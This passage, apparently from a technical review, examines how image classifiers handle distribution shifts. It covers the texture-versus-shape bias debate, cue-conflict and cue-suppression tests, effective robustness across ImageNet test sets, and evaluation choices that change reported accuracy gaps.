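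The few renditions in ImageNet's training set seem to have little effect on networks trained on it. The team trained ResNet-50s on about a million images that their classifier had identified as natural, and found no significant difference from networks trained on an equally large random sample of ImageNet. The original studies' results therefore still describe how these networks perform on an unfamiliar style. For a model trained on web images, a score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch mostly measures accuracy on a familiar kind of image. The score also depends on how the tester words the class descriptions, which a later section covers.

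### Renditions inside ImageNet itself

Some renditions got past ImageNet's workers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* marks 410 of them among the validation images that show a single class, which allows a comparison within one collection:

| Model | All single-class images (%) | Renditions (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8 | 79.0 | −9.8 |
| DINOv3 | 89.0 | 81.7 | −7.3 |
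| EVA-02 | 91.5 | 87.3 | −4.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 75.6 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.0 | 74.6 | −1.3 |

The paper calls the first three supervised models. SigLIP2 learned from captioned images, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are language models that accept images. The paper suggests that learning from language helps models recognise stylised objects. But all the CLIP models in the retraining experiment learned from captions, and the one trained without renditions still did badly. Another explanation is that models that learn from language usually train on web images, so they have probably seen many more renditions than a network trained on ImageNet.

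With only 410 images, each rendition score is also uncertain by about ±4 points, so the two language models' small drops could be due to chance. All the drops are far smaller than those in the first ImageNet-R results. The models are newer, and workers who were looking for photographs had to approve the images, so many of the images probably look more like photographs than ImageNet-R's cartoons and embroidery do.

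## Do drawings show that classifiers rely on texture?

A line drawing of an elephant shows the trunk, ears and outline but not the wrinkled grey skin. People still recognise it, while an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies more than three quarters of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. A popular explanation is that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by their texture, so they fail when a drawing removes it.

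The best evidence for this explanation comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested networks on 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and on grey copies, black silhouettes and edge drawings of them. Convolutional networks recognised nearly all the originals and the grey copies, but did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the edges. Neither colour nor background can explain this, because the networks could recognise the objects without colour and the backgrounds were already white. Texture also carries a lot of information about ImageNet's classes. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

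Geirhos and colleagues saw a confound in their result. The networks had trained on photographs and had never seen silhouettes or edge drawings, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The team therefore looked for a test with more natural-looking images. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have the same confound.

### Cue conflict images

A cue conflict image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from the 160 object photographs, and the textures came from 48 close-ups of things like fur or many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly.

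Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 classes. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The researchers converted the networks' answers to the same 16 classes and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

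The shape bias formula ignores answers that match neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith report that their ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias is 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, but about 40% of its answers matched neither cue. A network whose answers matched each cue a tenth as often would have the same shape bias.

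### Training on stylized pictures

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the texture bias was built into the architecture by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, and training a ResNet-50 on the results. In these pictures, texture no longer indicates the class. The trained network had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn to use shape. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

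Training on ordinary and stylized pictures together also made a ResNet-50 more robust to noise, blur and other synthetic corruptions. Its average corruption error, where lower is better, fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to the network's greater use of shape. But the network trained only on stylized pictures, which had the 81% shape bias, had an error of 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's. Its lower accuracy on clean pictures may partly explain this, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that shape bias itself makes networks robust.

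In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes, using both photographs and edge maps, which show an object's contours but no texture. Of 400 cue conflict images, the ordinary network classified 63 by shape, a network trained with stylized pictures classified 144, and the one trained with edge maps classified 155. Yet training with edge maps did not consistently improve robustness to corruptions, whereas training with stylized pictures did.

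Mummadi and colleagues also combined the methods by training on stylized edge maps, which gave the highest shape bias. Laying the original photograph over these maps restored the texture. This greatly reduced the shape bias but gave the best robustness. They conclude that stylizing improves robustness because it adds variety to the training pictures, and that shape bias is a by-product. Their evidence concerns noise, blur and similar corruptions in a small set of classes, so shape bias may still help classifiers recognise drawings. But when stylized training improves a score, we can't assume that greater use of shape is the reason.

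### How augmentation changes shape bias

Hermann and colleagues traced much of the texture bias to random cropping. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each picture, sometimes only 8% of its area. A small piece often shows fur or metal but not the whole outline, so texture becomes a more reliable cue than shape. Training on central crops instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

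They found no sign that convolutional networks have trouble learning shapes. In one test, they trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

The training objective (the task the network is trained to solve) mattered less than the alterations to the pictures. SimCLR trains a network without class labels by having it match differently altered copies of the same picture. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. When Hermann and colleagues trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations, the shape bias was 40.4%, so the alterations explain the difference.

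They also measured accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet (top-1, %) | ImageNet-Sketch (top-1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
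| + stronger alterations | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Shape bias more than tripled, rising by 42.7 points, and accuracy on sketches rose by 8.1 points. Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 points of the gain in accuracy but only 6.3 points of the rise in shape bias. Since ImageNet-Sketch is black and white, a network that relies less on colour should do better on it, whether or not the network uses outlines.

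The later changes may have helped more than the last column indicates, because ImageNet accuracy fell by almost 6 points while accuracy on sketches stayed about the same. But the network with a shape bias of 62.2% got about 70% of the sketches wrong. If texture bias, as measured by cue conflict images, were the main reason for failing on drawings, reducing it this much should have helped more.

### Three objections to cue conflict images

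In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the cue conflict experiment pushes networks towards texture answers and people towards shape answers.

They point out that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of outline. An image made from a chair's texture can contain recognisable parts of chairs, and a network that classifies it as a chair may be using those parts. The original method makes this hard to avoid for manufactured objects. Its bottle texture, for example, is a photograph of many complete bottles.

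Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, whereas the shape appears only once. Convolutional networks combine evidence from every part of an image, so the texture class is favored even if the network has no general preference for texture. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives this objection some support. When they filled silhouettes with a texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. They caution that these images are harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated.

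The last objection is that people answered by clicking icons that showed each class as a silhouette, which might have drawn their attention to shape. This seems unlikely to explain a shape bias of 95.9%. In another control, people still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape and choose the texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose measuring how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is weakened. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad classes and made four altered versions of each:

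- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, a kind of blur that smooths small variations but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

Twenty people saw one version of each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its class from a list of names without icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

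| Viewer | Global shape disrupted (%) | Local shape disrupted (%) | Texture reduced (%) | Colour removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The modern ResNet-50, which has the same architecture but a better training recipe, kept 62% with disrupted local shape, so training has a large effect here too.

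Part of this dispute is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they accept that a texture can contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues would count many of those small shapes as local shape. Both studies are consistent with a network that relies more on small-scale structure than on how the parts fit together. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the 3 × 3 shuffling destroyed the overall outline.

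### How well the suppression test works

The 80% and 28% figures are not a fair comparison, because the shuffling removed more of the shape than the bilateral filter removed of the texture. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained, on scales where the original picture scores 1. The filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape, while the 6 × 6 shuffling left 0.18 of the shape. A stronger blur would not solve this, since the box blur they tested cut texture to 0.19 but also cut shape to 0.36.

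Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet, and these may confuse a network. The texture scale counts any value above 1 as 1, so shuffled pictures get a perfect score for preserved texture even if the new edges have added fine detail. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results.

A small loss of accuracy also doesn't prove that a network ignores a cue. If a network can recognise a zebra from either its stripes or its outline, removing one of them won't lower its accuracy, even though it uses both. To address this, Burgert and colleagues also weakened two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape was left intact, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This test supports their conclusion better than the single-cue results do, though it relies on the same imperfect filters.

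People kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted, while the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. This is probably because people are better at using whatever is left in a damaged picture, not because they prefer shape less than the network does. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret as a measure of shape preference.

The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly used the validation pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. Such pictures probably contain several clear cues, so a network can still answer correctly when one is removed. The test also has only 16 broad classes, so the network doesn't need the texture that might separate two breeds of dog.

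Their own check on all 1,000 ImageNet classes suggests that this made texture look less important. A ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on average when they reduced texture, compared with 80% in the main experiment, and 24% when they disrupted local shape. Texture therefore matters much more for ordinary ImageNet classification than the main experiment implies. Disrupting local shape still lowered accuracy more than reducing texture did in 88% of the classes, although that comparison has the same difference in strength. Corn, zebras and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

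Burgert and colleagues have shown that the cue conflict result is poor evidence that networks mostly ignore shape. Texture may still be important, and their test can't rank the two cues fairly until it removes equal amounts of each.

### New measures in 2026

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue conflict images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, so people often can't tell which texture an image is supposed to show.

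Measured shape bias also depends on which classes the scoring includes. When it included all of ImageNet's classes, the networks' predictions matched the shape in 4% of cue conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. When it was limited to a smaller set of classes, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, although the images and networks are the same.

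Kim and colleagues propose REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that present shape or texture separately. It covers ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. A network's score on each image is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct class. Its shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. A ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on cue conflict images.

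Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately is a clear improvement. For example, Kim and colleagues damaged several ResNets by reducing their numerical precision from 32 bits to 2. On cue conflict images, the damaged networks appeared to prefer shape more than before, but the separate scores show that they had become worse at recognising both shape and texture.

The value of 0.49 is less informative because it depends on which classes are in the set. Kim and colleagues chose classes that networks can recognise well from one cue. A set with ten easier textures would have raised the ResNet-50's measured texture preference without any change in the network. Kim and colleagues also judge their measure partly by whether it gives the results they expected, such as no change in preference after training on adversarial examples, but that expectation could be wrong.

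In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) still call texture bias inherent to the convolutional architecture, which is hard to reconcile with the effects of training that Hermann and colleagues found. They compared a standard ResNeXt-50 with a version whose filters cover a wider area, a change that earlier work had found to increase shape bias. They retrained only the last layer on each new dataset. The wider filters raised accuracy on 100 classes of sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% but lowered accuracy on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. Making the network more shape-biased did little for sketches, and texture seems to be useful for telling dog breeds apart.

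Sawada and colleagues also propose a measure of how much a dataset depends on shape. They smooth each picture and calculate how similar the result is to the original. Sketches score 0.999 and dog photographs 0.699. Some of this difference probably comes from the blank paper around a sketch, which smoothing doesn't change, so the measure may partly reflect missing backgrounds.

### What a low score on drawings supports

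A drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch shows that a network depends on something in photographs that renditions lack or change. This need not be texture, since colour, background and the object's shape often change too.

A rough comparison suggests that texture explains only part of the drop in accuracy on drawings. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy after they used a filter to reduce texture. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 kept 29% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same classes (22.4%, compared with 76.6% on ImageNet). The filter removes only about half of the texture, so removing all of it would presumably lower accuracy further. But the filter also damages outlines somewhat, and the sketches differ from photographs in several other ways.

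Familiarity with drawings also has a large effect, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed by retraining CLIP without renditions. Their result doesn't rule out reliance on texture, because seeing drawings during training may be what teaches a network to manage without it. A network that has seen few drawings may therefore fail on them because it still relies on texture, so a score on drawings can't separate unfamiliarity from reliance on texture.

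Success on line drawings supports a safer inference than failure does. A network that does well on them can recognise those objects without photographic texture, however it learned to do so, though it may still use texture when it classifies photographs.

To attribute a drop in accuracy to texture, researchers would need several versions of the same pictures, each changing one more thing: the photograph, a grey copy, a grey copy without the background, one with the surface smoothed, and a line drawing with the same outline. The white-background photographs of Geirhos and colleagues come closest to this, and they rule out colour and background as causes for those 160 objects. It is still unclear how much of the remaining loss comes from missing texture and how much from the unfamiliar look of an edge drawing. Testing networks already trained on edge drawings of other classes would help separate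 the two.

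## What testing many models on all the sets shows

Taori and colleagues ran 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to find out whether robustness to one shift carries over to another. A training method that helps with drawings, for example, may not help with household objects in odd positions. Their testbed was about a hundred times larger than earlier ones. They measured each model's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts. Most of the methods meant to make models robust gave them little or no effective robustness on natural shifts.

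### Three kinds of natural shift

The models included 78 standard models, 86 that used a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet's training set contains. Taori and colleagues sorted their seven natural shifts into three kinds.

ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, served as dataset shifts, which are separately collected test sets with classes compatible with ImageNet's. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on all four fairly well. A line fitted to the standard models had an r² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust, where 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line. YTBB-Robust's classes match ImageNet's poorly, which probably explains its looser fit.

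Consistency shifts use the same two video collections to compare a model's accuracy on one frame with its accuracy when it must also classify up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly.

On ImageNet-A, the only adversarially filtered set of the seven, the trend bends at the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50. Less accurate models score close to chance (0.5% with 200 classes). For more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute the bend to the filtering and fitted the trend separately on each side. Later models closed the gap on ImageNet-A quickly, while progress on the unfiltered sets was slow even though their initial drops were smaller.

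### More training data, sometimes

Among models at least as accurate as a ResNet-50, the main outliers above the trend on dataset shifts were trained on far more data. Their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. An EfficientNet trained with 300 million Google images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images was slightly below the trend, so the quantity of data alone doesn't explain the gains.

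Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second, and on subsets of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. More images of the same kind therefore seem to move a model along the line rather than above it. The experiment covers only datasets smaller than ImageNet, so larger ones could have a different effect.

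Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SELECT*, varied how the training pictures were chosen. They assembled five alternatives to ImageNet's training set, each about the same size, by crowd labelling, searching the web dataset LAION or generating pictures. They trained more than 130 models. None of the cheaper methods improved on ImageNet overall. The smallest alternative, made up of LAION pictures similar to ImageNet's, still came second or third on every measure. However, their main results give one average for the five natural sets, which could hide a gain on sketches and a loss on ObjectNet.

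### Synthetic corruptions as a stand-in

If robustness to added noise or blur predicted robustness to natural shifts, researchers could skip the work of collecting new photographs. Taori and colleagues checked this by correlating models' robustness to synthetic changes with their effective robustness on natural sets:

| Natural set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial examples |
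|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The correlations are weak for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet and moderate for corruptions and video frames. On ImageNet-A, there was no correlation with either measure.

Robustness to some individual corruptions correlated better with effective robustness than the average over all corruptions did. For brightness changes, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.56. But models trained on pictures with altered brightness had no significant effective robustness on dataset shifts, so the correlation doesn't mean that such training helps. Similarly, a network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy on test pictures altered in the same way,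 compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but on neighbouring video frames the two networks lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

### The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues present ImageNet-R as clear evidence against the view that robustness techniques can't help with natural shifts. They report that using larger models and training on altered pictures both help. They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every technique that helped with synthetic corruptions also helped with real blur.

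The two groups measured different things. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly count a model as more robust if it has higher accuracy on the shifted set or a smaller gap in accuracy between the original and shifted sets. A ResNet-152 scored 41.3% on ImageNet-R and a ResNet-50 scored 36.1%, but the larger network was also better on photographs of the same classes (93.2% against 92.1%). If we assume, for a rough estimate, that the trend line has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, the ResNet-152's higher score on photographs predicts 39.9% on ImageNet-R, which would account for 3.8 of the 5.2 points between the two networks.

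The same objection doesn't apply to training on altered pictures, because DeepAugment and AugMix hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Taori and colleagues added a ResNet-50 trained with both methods to their testbed and found an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

The choice of test set therefore explains most of the disagreement about augmentation. Renditions differ from photographs in texture and colour, which DeepAugment distorts during training, and real blur resembles synthetic blur. Texture, colour and blur are not the main ways ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet differ from ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness when they excluded adversarial training and extra data.

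For another of their test sets, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. A ResNet-50's error rate was 27.2% on similar photographs, 28.6% on photographs taken with an older camera and 56.7% on photographs from France. The best augmentation reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%. They conclude that no technique they tested helps with every shift, which is compatible with Taori and colleagues' results.

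The groups also agree about extra data more than they seem to. Taori and colleagues, too, found that training first on the larger ImageNet database helped little on ImageNet-R, while some networks trained on far larger collections, such as the Instagram pictures, did much better. The highest effective robustness was 29.1 points, but much of that may come from renditions in the extra pictures.

### Adversarially trained models

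Adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples, usually lowers ordinary accuracy, which makes effective robustness easy to misread.

On video, adversarially trained models were less sensitive than expected to small differences between frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without adversarial training, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

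The results on renditions are more encouraging, though they vary between models. Among networks trained without extra data, an adversarially trained network with layers that remove noise from its internal signals had the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, at 22.7 points. It was 5.7 points more accurate on renditions than the corresponding ordinary network. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and colleagues' study was 4.7 points less accurate on renditions than the standard one. AdvProp, which mixes adversarial and ordinary pictures in training, had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R without extra data, at 57.8%. Taori and colleagues leave open why adversarial training helps with renditions.

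Adversarial training doesn't seem to help with new photographs. Three adversarially trained models in the testbed came from the same project as the noise-removing network, and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was between −0.1 and 0.6 points.

The loss of ordinary accuracy remains a problem in recent work on CLIP. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that the usual method, which trains CLIP further on adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures, noticeably weakens its ability to classify pictures from datasets it wasn't trained for. They suspect this happens because ImageNet covers much less than CLIP's original training data, and because the method matches many different pictures to one caption, such as "a photo of a dog". Their alternative uses a million captioned web pictures and keeps CLIP's original task of matching each picture with its own caption.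 They report better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets. Their main aim is resistance to deliberate attacks, so this is evidence more about the accuracy lost to adversarial training than about natural shifts.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-50s on pictures partly covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks became robust to new arrangements of the patterns but not to new colours. This is a different kind of adversarial training, but it had a similar limit, since robustness extended only to changes close to those in the training images.

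### When accuracy falls on a line

Effective robustness only makes sense if standard models follow a trend. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* to see how common such trends are. The linear fit had an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2, across 219 models, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. On CIFAR-10, older methods without neural networks, such as nearest neighbours, fell on the same lines as deep networks. So did networks stopped early in training and those trained on 1% to 80% of the data.

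The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can disappear completely. On slides of breast tissue, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and ranking the models by ordinary accuracy would have been nearly useless for finding the ones that could handle the change.

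Random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44. The group's theory predicts a line if the shift keeps the pattern of variation across pixels and changes only the overall size of that variation. Ordinary random noise doesn't meet this condition, because it changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to vary together. When the team gave the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 pictures, the R² rose to 0.93.

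The theory also predicts that the trend can break down if someone who knows the models chooses the shift. ImageNet-A is roughly such a case, since its pictures were selected with a ResNet-50. The bend in its trend fits the prediction, although the theory concerns much simpler data.

Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data can sometimes have lower accuracy after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation. A close linear fit on ImageNetV2 therefore doesn't guarantee one on another test set. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) gives one way to check for a trend without labelling new pictures. When accuracies before and after a shift fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer tend to fall on a line too.

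### Models with different training data

On photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch follow one trend line and networks trained first on ImageNet follow another, so a model's distance from the trend line depends on which models were used to fit it. The choice of ordinary test set creates a similar problem, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines for CLIP.

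Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the test set used as the reference. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. On ImageNetV2, the CLIP models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, and mostly less robust when a YFCC test set was. Suppose, for example, that a model trained on ImageNet and a model trained on captioned web pictures both score 50% on a shifted set. The ImageNet model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on a test set of web pictures, and the web model scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on the web pictures. The web model then does better on the shifted set than expected from its ImageNet accuracy, but if accuracy on web pictures is the reference, the ImageNet model is the one that does better than expected.

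Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies, x and y:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit x + w₂ · logit y + b.

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting a plane to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. For ImageNet-R, with ImageNet and LAION as the two datasets, R² rose from 0.216 with one reference to 0.982 with two. Adding a variable always improves a fit somewhat, but with 107 models that effect can't explain so large a rise.

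The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points, first with ImageNet as the only reference and then with both ImageNet and LAION. The last three rows show models that Shi and colleagues didn't use to fit the trend. The OpenCLIP models here are publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after further training on ImageNet.

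| Models | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −1.2 → +0.1 | −1.9 → +1.1 | −9.5 → −0.5 | −7.6 → −0.7 |
| CLIP, trained on LAION | +1.4 → 0.0 | +4.2 → +1.8 | +9.5 → −0.7 | +8.7 → −1.1 |
| OpenCLIP | +4.7 → +0.4 | +6.9 → −1.4 | +39.8 → +7.5 | +38.9 → −1.3 |
| CLIP, then ordinary training on ImageNet | −0.1 → +0.5 | −4.1 → −2.3 | −4.5 → +2.3 | +3.5 → +7.5 |
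| CLIP, then WiSE-FT | +1.7 → +0.8 | +1.5 → +0.3 | +13.1 → +7.4 | +16.8 → +10.2 |

CLIP looks far more robust than ImageNet models when the comparison uses one reference, but most of the difference disappears when it uses two. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no advantage in effective robustness over standard classifiers.

That conclusion is easy to overstate, because the OpenCLIP models do recognise many more sketches than ImageNet models with similar ImageNet accuracy, which matters to anyone who needs to classify sketches. The second reference set comes from LAION, which contains many renditions, so controlling for accuracy on it probably also controls for some of the skill that the sketches test. The corrected figures concern the source of CLIP's advantage, and they show that the advantage is about what one would expect from its training data.

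The method also requires knowing each model's training data, which rules out many commercial models. Shi and colleagues labelled the LAION test pictures automatically, by matching captions with class names, so some labels are probably wrong. They left out ImageNet-A because its filtering makes it behave differently.

### Whether the sets agree

A model above the trend on one set is often not above it on the others. DeepAugment raises effective robustness on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The adversarially trained networks show much the same pattern, with higher effective robustness on renditions but not on ImageNetV2. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model without renditions, it lost most of its advantage on renditions but not on photographs.

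CLIP models trained on LAION are above the trend on all four sets in the table when ImageNet is the only reference, but their advantage ranges from 1.4 to 9.5 points. An average over the sets would mostly reflect the renditions.

Results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch match most closely, partly because the two sets share some drawings, but the results can still differ. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP models were 4.5 points below the one-reference trend on ImageNet-R and 3.5 points above it on ImageNet-Sketch. Good results on either set are a poor guide to results on ObjectNet, where the same models were 4.1 points below the trend.

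The sets also differ in how much information they add to a model's ImageNet accuracy. ImageNetV2 adds the least, because ImageNet accuracy predicts almost every model's ImageNetV2 accuracy to within a few points. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ by tens of points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, largely depending on whether they trained on web pictures.

### Recent models

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after a change, averaged over six kinds of change that include ImageNet-R, synthetic corruptions and pasted objects. The largest version of DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, did best, with an average failure rate of 10.3%. SigLIP models, which learned from captioned web pictures, about 155 times as many as DINOv2 used,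 came close. A Swin transformer trained on the larger ImageNet database had a rate of 16.8%.

The fitted effect of data is modest. On the fitted curve, going from 1.2 million pictures to 22 billion lowers the expected failure rate from about 36% to 23%, and part of that drop is due to model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Model size had a much stronger effect. A tenfold increase in size went with a 13-point lower failure rate, compared with 3 points for ten times more data.

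These averages don't show which of the five sets still separate strong models. Only ImageNet-R is among the six kinds of change. Its renditions have no matching original photographs, so a failure rate for it has to come from comparing two different sets of pictures. The measure also doesn't fully correct for ordinary accuracy, since more accurate models tend to lose a smaller share of their correct answers. Ranking the strongest current models on natural shifts would require separate scores on each of the five sets, using the same class lists for every model and, for models like CLIP, the same class descriptions.

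## Evaluation choices that change the reported gap

A standard ResNet-50 scores 36.1% on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The accuracy gap is 40 points relative to the network's accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes (76.1%), and 56 points relative to its accuracy on photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R (92.1%).

### The classes in the baseline

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A leave out classes that are easy to confuse, so their 200 classes are easier than the full 1,000. Measuring baseline accuracy on all 1,000 classes therefore understates the gap and can even make it negative. The CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested scored 66.7% on ImageNet and 74.0% on ImageNet-R. These scores don't show that the model recognises cartoons and sculptures better than photographs, because the ImageNet score includes hundreds of harder classes.

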